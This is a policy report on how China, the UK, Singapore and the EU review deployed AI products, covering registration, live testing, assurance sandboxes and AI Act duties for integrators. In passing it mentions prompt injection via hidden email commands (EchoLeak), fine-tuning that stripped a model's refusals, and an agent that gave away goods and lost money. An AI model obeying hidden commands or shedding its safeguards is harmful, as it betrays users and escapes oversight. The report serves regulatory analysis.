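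Providers must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial regulator in any of three situations:

- They launch a humanlike service or add humanlike functions to an existing one.
- New technology causes a major change in the service.
- The service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

This comes closer to defining substantial modification than anything in the registration rules, and it can require a new review of a product whose weights have not changed. The user thresholds also reflect the larger public risk that the same companion poses when more people rely on it. App stores have to check that humanlike apps have completed the required assessments and filings.

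The rules also bar providers from offering virtual partners or relatives to minors and from designing services to induce emotional dependence. If a user clearly expresses suicidal intent, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Testing the model alone could measure how it replies to a distressed user, but not whether the company has an emergency contact on file or staff ready to call.

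Three of China's largest technology companies responded by withdrawing these agents from their apps. Tencent removed them from Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would do the same in Doubao and Qwen on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. Users had created many of the agents by giving a chatbot a name, a personality and a role. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Sang Jitao of Beijing Jiaotong University links the withdrawals to two features of the software around the model, the agents' roles and their long-term memory, which can make users feel that they are talking to a real person.

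Doubao's notice gave only "product adjustment" as the reason. In *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务* (Li, 2026), someone who works on content safety for AI products says the companies had not finished the new safety assessments. ByteDance directed users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, which suggests it wanted to keep the regulated service apart from its main product. In *AI拟人化新规正式落地* (Song and Wen, 2026), the Peking University law professor Xue Jun blames the cost of compliance and the vagueness of "emotional interaction", which made it safer for companies to withdraw everything than to guess what the term covered.

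The withdrawals also removed some useful tools that the rules exempt. Zhen reports that the apps had also offered task-based agents, and that neither Qwen nor Yuanbao had said whether the agents would return. In September and October the CAC's notice listed one humanlike service among the 133 new filings.

The new rules also leave some doubt about who is responsible. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, argue that the rules do not clearly identify the regulated parties, and propose separate duties for direct and indirect providers as well as a risk test in advance. A companion app built on another company's model raises this problem, since the model's tendency to flatter may come from the developer's training while the integrator wrote the character.

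### Content control and other risks

The main purpose of the registration scheme is to control what AI systems tell the public. Article 17 applies to services that could influence public opinion, and applicants in Guangzhou submit lists of blocked keywords. The first content rule in the Interim Measures requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits, among other things, output that incites subversion of state power. The advocacy group Human Rights in China says political requirements are increasingly part of how AI systems are designed and operated (HRIC, 2026). The Measures also cover discrimination, privacy, trade secrets and accuracy, so a regulator could use the same powers for other kinds of safety.

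Content tests would catch some failures better than others. An official with an unfiltered test account might have discovered how readily Grok would repeat extremist posts, but xAI's later change to Grok's instructions would probably not have required a new registration. For an assistant like Copilot, the description of data flows and plug-ins that Sabio considers typical could reveal the connections that EchoLeak exploited. There is no public evidence that local officials look for this combination of connections or test for hidden commands.

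Outsiders can't judge how strict the checks are, because the CAC's notices count the apps and services that completed the procedures but omit rejected applications, the changes officials demanded, and test results. A customer can conclude from a registration number that a company identified itself and its model to a local office, but not that anyone tested whether the app could leak a client's files.

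The list could still be useful if a serious flaw appeared in a widely used model. Local offices should be able to use it to find the registered apps that call that model and the companies that run them. That would depend on companies reporting when they switch models, and the published notices don't show how often they do.

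## Live testing of AI products in the United Kingdom and Singapore

China's registration procedure covers hundreds of apps, but the public learns almost nothing about how officials test them. Britain's financial regulator and Singapore's digital agency have together taken only about 30 products into testing, always with the companies' agreement. Both have explained why they chose to test the whole product instead of the model inside it.

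### Why the Financial Conduct Authority tests systems

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial companies and markets in the UK. In January 2025 its chief executive told the prime minister that it would rely on existing rules instead of writing new ones for AI. Companies then had to work out how those rules apply to products such as a chatbot that helps people invest. According to the FCA's *Proposal for AI Live Testing* (2025), 75% of the 118 companies in a recent survey already used AI, but mostly for internal work that didn't directly benefit customers. Many had built a working prototype but never launched it.

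The FCA responded with AI Live Testing, a voluntary scheme in which a company runs a nearly finished AI product with real customers while the regulator gives advice and follows the results. In the original proposal the FCA wrote mostly about testing "AI models". By January 2026 it had become more precise. The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* define an AI system as five things together:

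- the model
- information about the setting in which the company uses it, and the main risks there
- governance, including the people who supervise it
- the methods for evaluating it
- the controls on what goes in and what comes out

This definition includes the company's own oversight and test methods, which customers never see. It doesn't mention tools or permissions, though companies must explain the system's technical architecture early in the process.

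Towers (2026), who heads the FCA's data science unit, explains this choice in *AI Live Testing*. Towers says people often ask whether the scheme tests foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies build on. The FCA's view is that the risks and benefits of a use of AI can only be understood in context, at the company deploying it. This is hard to dispute for a bank's chatbot, but it leaves open whether someone else should test if the underlying model can help with weapons or hacking, which is outside the FCA's job.

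### The three phases

Each product spends about six months in the scheme, depending on how soon there is enough data to judge it. In the *discovery* phase, the company explains what the system is for, who oversees it, how it works and how the company has tested it so far. The discussion also covers security, outsourcing and possible effects on consumers and markets. The aim is to agree on the main risks.

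In the next phase, *framework validation*, the reviewers examine the company's plan for testing the system before and after launch, including its safeguards and the data it will monitor. They judge the plan mainly by how well it addresses the risks identified in the discovery phase.

In the last phase, *AI system testing*, the company itself runs the system in the live market and monitors it for those risks. It then assesses the findings jointly with the FCA, which may ask to see the monitoring data.

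Advai, a London AI testing company, provides technical expertise. It sees everything that companies send to the FCA, and its staff work on FCA laptops under confidentiality agreements. The FCA's tender notice, *AI Live Testing Support* (2025), put the contract at £375,000 before tax for up to a year. That is about £25,000 for each of the scheme's 15 places so far. The real cost of a review is higher, because this figure leaves out FCA staff time and the companies' own work, and because testing has continued past the latest end date in the tender. However, part of the contract is for help with publications.

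The first cohort joined in October 2025. Its seven members were Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. In spring 2026 the FCA (2026) announced eight more: Aereve, Barclays, Coadjute, Experian, GoCardless, Palindrome, UBS and Lloyds Banking Group, which again took part through Scottish Widows. They began testing in April. Their products include support for investment decisions, explanations of credit scores, agents that make payments, and money laundering and identity checks. The FCA did not say which company was testing which product.

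The FCA has postponed its evaluation of the scheme twice. It first proposed a report for spring 2026, then for the end of that year, and now for the first quarter of 2027.

### A lender's credit model as an example

The FCA's 2025 proposal uses a hypothetical case to illustrate what a test might involve. A lender has built or bought a model that predicts which applicants will repay. The lender wants to lend to more people without losing much more money. The model might wrongly reject people from certain groups or rely on poor outside data. It might also reject so many applicants in a recession that it makes the recession worse.

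The lender could track approval rates, interest rates and loan terms across demographic groups and regions to look for unfair refusals. It could also track how many borrowers default in good and bad economic times to check whether the model judges risk well. It would record how the system reached individual decisions, decide when a person must review one, and write a procedure for switching the system off. During the test, it could limit the number of loans, add human checks or use historical data alongside the live results.

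Most of these figures depend on who applies to this lender and where it sets its approval threshold, so a pre-release test of the model could not have produced them.

Six months is a short time for some of these checks, because few borrowers default that quickly and the economy is unlikely to go through both an upturn and a downturn. Limiting the number of loans protects customers but makes the results less informative. To detect a rise in the default rate from 5% to 6% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of spotting a real change), the lender would need about 8,000 loans approved by the new system and 8,000 by the old one. Historical data can fill some of the gap, though it can't show how customers respond to the new system. Unequal approval rates would become visible much sooner, because every application is either approved or rejected.

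### What companies objected to

The FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025) covers 67 responses to the proposal, only 15 of them from companies that the FCA regulates. The rest came from consultancies, AI companies, universities, trade associations and others, including Advai, which later became the FCA's technical partner. Respondents generally welcomed the scheme. Most of their complaints were about how hard it is to put AI into use at all, and the FCA reported them without endorsing them.

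Many complaints concerned models bought from other companies. Suppliers may be unable or unwilling to describe a model's algorithms, its known biases or its margins of error. Some large models change continuously, and customers can't see the changes. Some respondents said that financial companies therefore tend to use only models they built themselves. Others feared that the FCA would blame them for not testing a supplier's model thoroughly enough. They wanted the scheme to explore a company's responsibilities when its supplier won't explain a model.

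A serious problem for any review of integrators is that an integrator can describe its own instructions, data connections and staff, but only the developer knows how the model was trained or when it will next change. A bank may learn little about a product from a test that ends in June if the developer updates the model in July.

Respondents also disagreed about whether anyone can evaluate these systems adequately. Some asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is needed, and how the threshold should vary between uses. Others asked whether an AI system has to match the people who do the job now or clearly outperform them. They pointed out that a system can behave very differently in use than it did in earlier tests, and that validating every model is expensive. A few warned that when agents pass work to one another, testing each agent separately would miss faults in how they interact.

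Companies were often unclear about who should look after a system after launch. British rules make senior managers in finance personally accountable for the areas they run and require them to show that they took "reasonable steps" to prevent failures. A few respondents said that managers hold back because nobody knows what counts as reasonable steps with AI. One company noticed that colleagues expected an AI system to be nearly perfect even when it already performed better than a person reasonably could.

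Respondents asked the FCA to keep the scheme separate from its ordinary supervision of companies. A few wanted a safe harbour, under which a company that shared its test results, including failures, would get some reassurance from the regulator. The FCA's January 2026 terms include neither, but they allow the FCA to give a company individual guidance and to waive or modify a rule where appropriate.

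### Singapore's pilot

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons for testing applications instead of models. First, the tolerance for error depends on context, so a hospital can accept far fewer invented facts than an internal helpdesk can. Second, a product that connects a model to a company's existing data and software is more complex and can fail in more places than the model alone. The foundation considers work on model safety necessary but not sufficient.

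The pilot had five ground rules:

1. The application had to use at least one large language model or a model that also handles other material, such as images.
2. It had to be in use already or on its way to launch. Prototypes did not qualify.
3. The work had to be technical testing, not a check of whether the company followed the right procedures.
4. Testers had to examine the application and not only the underlying model.
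5. The tester had to be a different organisation from the one that built or deployed the application.

The last rule makes the Singapore tests more independent than the British ones, in which companies test their own systems. But the rule against checking procedures excludes much of what the FCA discusses in its discovery phase, such as who is accountable for the system.

The pilot matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing companies from Singapore and eight other places. The applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare. They summarised documents, answered questions, translated, classified records and wrote code, among other tasks. Twelve were for the organisations' own staff and five for outside users. In 12 cases a person checked the system's work or took part in it.

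### What the testers learned

Choosing what to test took more effort than expected. According to the AI Verify Foundation, most deployers were interested in three kinds of risk: inaccurate or unreliable answers, breaches of rules that apply to the particular use, and unsafe content. Leaks of confidential data, as in EchoLeak, were not among them.

Testers rarely used standard benchmark datasets, except to check for unsafe content in products for outside users. They mostly built test data for each product, because no deployer had suitable data ready. Many also had people attack the product or simulated unusual situations. The email assistant for accountants would need similar tests, which might include messages involving two clients with the same surname, a question about an old tax year, and a message with a hidden command.

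The foundation also recommends checking the steps inside an application as well as its final output. The email assistant might write a correct letter after opening the wrong client's folder, and a tester who read only the letter would miss the mistake. The foundation considers these checks necessary for agents.

Participants mostly used human reviewers or another language model to grade the results. The foundation sees model judges as necessary because people can't read everything, but only with careful design and calibration by human experts. To see why, suppose 20 of 1,000 letters contain a serious mistake, and the judge catches 95% of the bad letters but wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. It would flag 19 bad letters and 49 good ones, or 6.8% of the total, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Sometimes a simpler method works better, such as using an ordinary program to check whether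 a recipient's address is in the client's file.

These findings are mostly about how to test. The foundation's summary doesn't report how many of the 17 products did badly or what their owners changed as a result, so it is more useful to testers than to a government that wants to know how safe such products are.

### The later sandbox and guidance

IMDA and the foundation made the scheme permanent on 7 July 2025 as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes how it works. Companies that build or deploy AI applications can join, as can testing companies that want to try out their methods and meet customers. Each test lasts up to three months and leads to a published case study or report. An application also has to add something new to what the organisers know. That makes sense for a research programme, but it might exclude a widely used product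 that is similar to ones already tested.

IMDA has also drafted a Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. The AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks in the consultation version: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of data, and vulnerability to attack. Sandbox tests now also cover harm to health and safety, lack of human oversight, and breaches of regulations.

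Participants in the pilot wanted common standards, so that two testers who examined the same system would reach the same result. Several also asked for official accreditation of testing companies. Accreditation would help buyers tell good testers from bad ones, but some of those who asked for it run testing companies and would benefit commercially.

In January 2026 IMDA published separate guidance on agents, the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is also voluntary. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, set points at which a person has to approve its actions, test and monitor agents, and tell users what the agents can do.

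### Responsibility for agents in the UK

On 30 October 2026, four British regulators published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which carry out tasks on a person's behalf. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) consists of the FCA, the competition and consumer authority (CMA), the data protection regulator and the communications regulator, Ofcom. According to Loosemore's summary in *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), the law still applies to AI agents, particularly to the companies that offer them to consumers. An agent's autonomy therefore doesn't reduce its deployer's responsibility when the agent breaks the law.

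The CMA had already explained in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business that uses an agent to deal with customers is responsible for what the agent does in the same way as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

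In one of the CMA's examples, a business uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The business should set up the agent to respect customers' legal rights and follow the company's returns policy, and test it before launch. Someone with suitable experience should then regularly read the agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent keeps ignoring an extended returns period, the business should quickly correct the agent's instructions. If the business bought the agent, it should check that the supplier took these steps.

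The FCA took the same approach in November. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the regulator reminded financial companies that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) also sets expectations for technology providers and social media platforms, which the FCA doesn't usually supervise.

This approach gives deployers a strong reason to be careful. Its weakness, which financial companies raised in 2025, is that a deployer is responsible for the whole system but may not get enough information from the supplier to check the model. A large bank can insist on better information in its contract, but a small accountancy practice would probably have to accept its software company's terms, and the software company would have to accept the developer's.

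Regulators also depend on companies to approach them before launch. On 16 November the DRCF (2026) published a joint letter to ministers about personal agents. Loosemore quotes its complaint that companies' engagement "has not been consistently early or open" across the regulators, although some had come forward early.

### Volunteers and the goal of adoption

The companies in both schemes are probably more careful than average. To join AI Live Testing, a company had to have a well-developed product, identify its risks, do some testing and show that governance had influenced the design. Singapore's deployers agreed to let outsiders test their applications. Companies that had done no testing, or had something to hide, would be unlikely to apply, though regulators would most want to examine them.

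The cohorts are also small. The FCA planned for five to ten companies in each and got seven and eight. The FCA's *FS25/5* (2025) shows that it extended the application deadline both times, the second time from 2 March to 24 March 2026. That may mean suitable applicants were scarce, though the FCA hasn't said so. China's registration scheme covers far more products, although its officials may spend far less time on each.

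Both schemes are also partly meant to get more companies to use AI. Applicants to the FCA must show that their product could contribute to UK economic growth, and the FCA has a legal objective to support growth alongside its duty to protect consumers. Singapore's pilot was based on the belief that generative AI can do enormous good if organisations adopt it widely, and one of its aims was to develop a market for testing services. Promoting AI use doesn't necessarily conflict with testing it well. Companies may come forward because the regulator is offering help, and a bank that tests its chatbot properly serves customers better than one that launches it untested. But an organiser that wants more AI in use has less reason to publish a finding that a type of product isn't ready.

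The FCA's proposed measures of success include the number of companies that applied and tested successfully, the types of model, the uses, the effect on the market, and evidence of good outcomes for consumers. They don't include the number of products that companies delayed, changed or withdrew because of a test. However, the FCA's *AI in financial services*, published in October 2026, gives examples of good practice and areas for improvement, drawn partly from live testing.

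### When a product does badly

Neither scheme can keep a product off the market, unlike a regulator with binding approval powers. The FCA can suspend or end a company's participation at any time, and the company must tell the FCA if its use of AI changes materially. But ending participation doesn't by itself stop the company from selling the product. AI Live Testing isn't an audit or a certification, so the FCA has no certificate to withdraw. The Singapore sandbox gives no regulatory approval either, and the scheme itself wouldn't penalize a company that disliked its results.

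The FCA does have other powers, because it already regulates most of the companies that take part. If a test showed that a lender was treating customers unlawfully, the FCA could act under its existing rules. This is also why some respondents wanted the scheme kept apart from supervision, since companies may hide problems from testers who report to their supervisor. But if testers don't report to the supervisor, a dangerous product could finish its six months and stay on sale without the supervisor learning what the test had found. The FCA's terms do not specify whether testers report to supervisors. They require the FCA to treat confidential information in line with its legal obligations and leave the rest to its discretion.

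## The EU AI Act's rules for companies that modify and deploy AI

Unlike the British and Singaporean schemes, the EU AI Act can keep a product off the market. The Act has been in force since August 2024, and its heaviest duties apply to a list of *high-risk* uses. A company that rebrands, alters or repurposes another company's system can become responsible for those duties. But most companies will check their own high-risk systems, and the duties don't begin until December 2027 at the earliest.

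### How a use becomes high-risk

Most of the Act's duties fall on the *provider*, the company that puts an AI system or model on the market under its own name. For the accountants' email assistant, the laboratory is the provider of the model, the software company is the provider of the assistant, and the accountancy practice is the deployer.

The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is AI that is itself a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or that keeps such a product safe, if the law requires an outside body to assess the product. The second covers eight areas of use listed in Annex III. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.

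The duties that apply to an AI agent depend on its use rather than its model's ability. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, a guide from an industry foundation, explains that few duties may apply to an agent built on a powerful model if it only summarises internal documents, while one that screens job applicants may be high-risk. American and British pre-release testing takes nearly the opposite approach, starting with the most capable models.

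A system in one of the eight areas can still avoid the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider makes that judgement itself, writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, keeping this registration but reducing the information required.

### What a provider must show before sale

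The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, use training and test data of sufficient quality, write technical documentation and run a quality management system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. British financial companies complained that suppliers wouldn't give them figures of this kind.

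Before selling the system, the provider carries out a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets all these requirements. The provider does this without any outside body for every area in Annex III except biometrics, according to The Art of Service, a compliance publisher. Consistent with this, the July amendments list the kinds of AI that outside assessors can apply to check, and the only Annex III systems on the list are biometric ones, such as remote face recognition. Makers of biometric systems can also assess themselves if they have fully applied the official standards. Medical devices and similar products go through the procedures in their own safety laws.

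A company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants decides for itself whether the tool meets the Act's requirements. No public authority examines the product before launch, so this isn't a deployment-context review. National authorities can ask for the documents later and take a failing product off the market. The provider must monitor the system after launch and report serious incidents. This is similar to the FCA's live testing, where companies also test their own systems, but under the Act the requirements are binding and no regulator follows the tests.

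### What a deployer must do

A deployer's duties are lighter. Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), a law firm's summary of Article 26, lists five:

- use the system according to its instructions
- put competent people in charge of overseeing it and support them
- look after the quality of the data it receives
- monitor how it works
- tell those concerned about risks and suspend its use

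Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and public authorities must register the systems they use, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

Article 27 requires some deployers, mainly public bodies, to assess how a high-risk system might affect people's fundamental rights. This is the closest the Act comes to a review of how one organisation uses AI, though the organisation writes the assessment itself. Since July, deployers have been able to refer to an assessment they already made under data protection law instead of repeating it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest models, must supply a template for the Article 27 assessment.

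### How a company takes over the provider's duties

The European Commission's *Article 25*, the current text of the rule with the July changes, gives three ways in which another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

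The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must still give the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, a description of known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

The term "substantial modification" is broad. Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, it covers any change that may affect the system's compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and any change of intended purpose. The modified system is then legally new and needs a new conformity assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires this even if the system stays with the organisation already using it. Changes to systems that keep learning after sale are exempt if the provider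 set them out in the original assessment.

Replacing the underlying model would seem to qualify at least as easily as installing a new operating system. It is less clear whether a developer's smaller update to the same model would qualify, and the integrator may not know about the update. Restoring a few old instructions, as xAI says it did with Grok, would qualify if it made a high-risk system less compliant. This test is better than one that counts changed lines, but no one can apply it until someone notices the effect.

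The Brussels think tank CERRE points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that AI systems change frequently. In June, the AI Office was still writing guidelines on substantial modification and how duties pass between companies.

### The one-third rule for modified models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply whatever the models are used for. Developers must tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most capable models, classified under the Act as having *systemic risk*, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and protect them against theft.

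The Act doesn't specify when a company that fine-tunes a general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of a new one, but the Commission set a threshold in a 2025 guideline. According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a company takes on the duties of a model provider if its modification uses more than one third as many computing operations as the original model's training.

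On the outside estimate of about $2 \times 10^{25}$ training operations for GPT-4, the line would be

$$\frac{1}{3} \times 2 \times 10^{25} \approx 6.7 \times 10^{24}$$

The threshold at which a company modifying GPT-4 would become a provider is more than twice the estimated computing used to train GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% as much computing as the original training, according to Williams and colleagues. For GPT-4, 1% would be $2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about one thirty-third of that threshold.

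Companies often don't know how much computing a developer used. If they can't estimate it, the guideline sets the threshold at one third of a fixed figure. For models with systemic risk, that figure is $10^{25}$ operations, so the threshold would be $3.3 \times 10^{24}$, still about 17 times what a 1% fine-tune would use.

Nearly all the modifications in the fine-tuning experiments fall far below both thresholds, including the training on ten examples that removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues found to raise a model's abilities also fall far below them. A company could therefore make a model much more capable, or much less safe, without becoming its provider.

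Scaffolding, new instructions, a connection to a mail server, and a larger token budget never count, because they use no training compute. The rule also covers some harmless changes. For a small model trained with $10^{23}$ operations, the threshold would be $3.3 \times 10^{22}$, and a company might cross it by training the model on a large amount of ordinary Finnish text.

The threshold has the advantage that companies can usually tell whether it applies to them. Williams and colleagues contrast specific criteria like this one with general ones, such as whether a company has reason to believe that its changes raise risk to an unacceptable level. General criteria are closer to what regulators care about, but leave companies unsure whether the law applies to them. Williams and colleagues favour combining the two. A broad rule would also cover many companies. By late 2023, more than 18,000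 organisations were using Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows modifications.

Staying below the threshold doesn't exempt a company from the high-risk rules, which depend on what a system does. A bank that lightly fine-tunes a model to score loan applicants would still have to meet them. The gap concerns products whose use isn't listed as high-risk, such as the email assistant, and companies that publish altered models without building a product.

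### What applies now and what the EU postponed

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them in its July amendments, six days before that date, because official standards were late and many countries hadn't set up the authorities to enforce the rules. The delay covers Articles 25, 26 and 27, so a company that takes over someone else's high-risk system has no provider duties yet.

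| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Transparency for systems that talk to people or generate content | 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for the eight listed areas of use | 2 December 2027 |
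| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The political agreement reached in May left the August date for general-purpose models unchanged, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, August 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For at least 16 months, the EU can therefore inspect a model under binding rules while the equivalent rules for a recruitment tool built on it do not yet apply.

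The postponement also gives companies a reason to launch early. The high-risk duties will apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. One sale before the deadline also exempts later copies of the same type and model. A company could launch a CV-ranking agent in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting the requirements, as long as it didn't change the design significantly. Most software companies couldn't avoid such changes for long, but they might be tempted to describe their updates as minor. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

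The new bans on intimate images come closer than the Act's other rules to a safety test for every image product. They cover a system built for another purpose if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images without significant technical changes and lacks reasonable safeguards. The safeguards can be in the model or around it, and include refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that a model has no information about consent. The amendment's introduction addresses consent in the product instead, stating that a system intended for intimate images should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

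### Which authority supervises the product

The July amendments also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of systems whose maker, or a company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. The office also supervises systems built into the largest online platforms. Exceptions include AI in regulated products and most systems that financial institutions provide. The office can enter business premises, order a company to provide access to its system and explain how it works, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

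Grok on X would come under the AI Office, since xAI developed the model and X is one of the designated platforms. The version of Microsoft 365 Copilot in which researchers found EchoLeak would probably come under a national authority, because the model came from OpenAI, and so would the accountants' email assistant.

Supervision is therefore more awkward for integrators. One authority can question xAI about its model, its instructions and its changes to the bot, but for an integrator's product, the Commission alone supervises the model and a national authority supervises everything around it. If an assistant obeyed a command hidden in an email, each authority could investigate only part of the cause. National authorities can ask the AI Office to look into systems it supervises, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act, but this procedure doesn't cover a product built on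 another company's model.

### An office agent that starts to rank job applicants

Answering clients' tax questions is not a listed high-risk use, so the software company has to follow little more than the Act's transparency rules for its email assistant. Fine-tuning on a few thousand old letters falls far below the one-third threshold. The Act would not require anyone to check whether the fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals, whether the assistant could open the wrong client's folder, or whether a person approved outgoing mail. Data protection law might separately require some of these checks.

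Suppose a partner at the accountancy practice now connects the assistant to the hiring inbox and asks it to rank applicants for a trainee post. AAIF uses almost the same example, a document summariser connected to hiring records. The weights and software haven't changed, but employment is on the Annex III list. The practice becomes the provider under Article 25 if it has changed the assistant's intended purpose. From December 2027 it would then need a risk management process, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, and it may have no staff who know how to produce any of them.

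The practice would need the software company's help, but the company can avoid its duty to help by specifying in advance that customers must not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Most companies would probably do this, since they lose nothing by doing so. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its AI to agree in writing on information and technical access. The July amendments added fines for breaking this rule. A small practice would still find it hard to make a reluctant supplier sign. The software company would also need similar help from the laboratory.

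The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 make such exclusions harder to rely on. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), the draft treats a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its purpose and rules out high-risk uses in all its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone isn't enough if those materials show that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that advertises an agent for "any office task" would struggle to meet that standard, while the maker of an assistant that only handles accountants' mail should find it much easier. The draft would therefore reward integrators for building narrower products.

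Suppose the software company sells a recruitment version in which a person approves every rejection, and later lets the agent send rejections overnight without approval. High-risk systems must provide for human oversight, among other things, so removing the approval step may affect compliance and would probably require a new conformity assessment. The same change to the tax version would require no further steps.

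### Where the duties fit agents badly

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes AI systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks when companies deploy them, but agents often have neither. Their paper begins with an Anthropic experiment in which Claude ran a small vending machine business. The agent did poorly at first, but an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices. When the Wall Street Journal ran the same system at its headquarters, the agent lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This is one anecdote, but it shows that the people around an agent can strongly affect its behavior even when its configuration hasn't changed.

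Gardhouse and colleagues think Article 15's accuracy requirement works for systems with right answers, such as image recognition, but works poorly for an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance, where no single decision is clearly correct. Consistency measures don't help much, because they mostly track how accuracy varies over time. Robustness fits agents better, but the Act describes it mainly in terms of technical faults and backup systems, and an agent may pursue its goal in a way nobody intended without any technical fault.

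The objection to accuracy seems strongest for agents that exercise discretion. Many office tasks have parts that a tester can mark right or wrong, such as whether a refund followed the company's returns policy or a letter went to the right client. The Act asks only for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so providers can choose measures like these or ones that make their systems look good.

Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life, which suits agents better than a single test before sale. But it covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out harms from unforeseen interactions with people and other systems.

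Gardhouse and colleagues' most important criticism for integrators and their customers is that Article 26 requires little of deployers, even though deployers decide which tools an agent can use, what it has permission to do and where it works. The researchers count only logging and monitoring as duties that affect an agent's performance. That seems slightly too harsh, since deployers must also appoint competent overseers and follow the provider's instructions. A provider could, for example, instruct that the agent must never send messages without approval, and the deployer would have to comply. But the limits on permissions would then depend on the quality of the provider's instructions, and they would bind only deployers of high-risk systems.

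The Act addresses these problems most strongly at the model level. Developers of models with systemic risk can follow a voluntary code of practice, which includes testing models with tools and scaffolding, considering how they behave as agents and leaving a safety margin. Gardhouse and colleagues find this framework comparatively comprehensive, but note that a developer can't fully anticipate the risks of a particular combination of tools, software and workplace. They also doubt that safeguards designed to block a single harmful request will stop an agent that does harm through a long series of ordinary steps.

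### The Commission's position on agents

In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the Act already covers agents. It explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. Robin Staes-Polet of The Future Society, a nonprofit, reads the Act the same way in the talk *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*. The Commission calls its views "only preliminary" and says it may develop further strategies. It has invited bids for technical work on evaluating agents' safety and security.

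The Commission's answer establishes that the rules apply but doesn't address the complaint that they fit badly. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, had already asked the Commission whether it planned a dedicated strategy for agents. According to MLex's *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, the reply from Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital policy, prompted doubts about whether agents always qualify as AI systems under the Act.

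The July amendments now mention agents by name, listing "Agentic AI" among the technologies that outside assessors can apply to check. But providers will assess most high-risk agents internally, so outside assessors won't check them.

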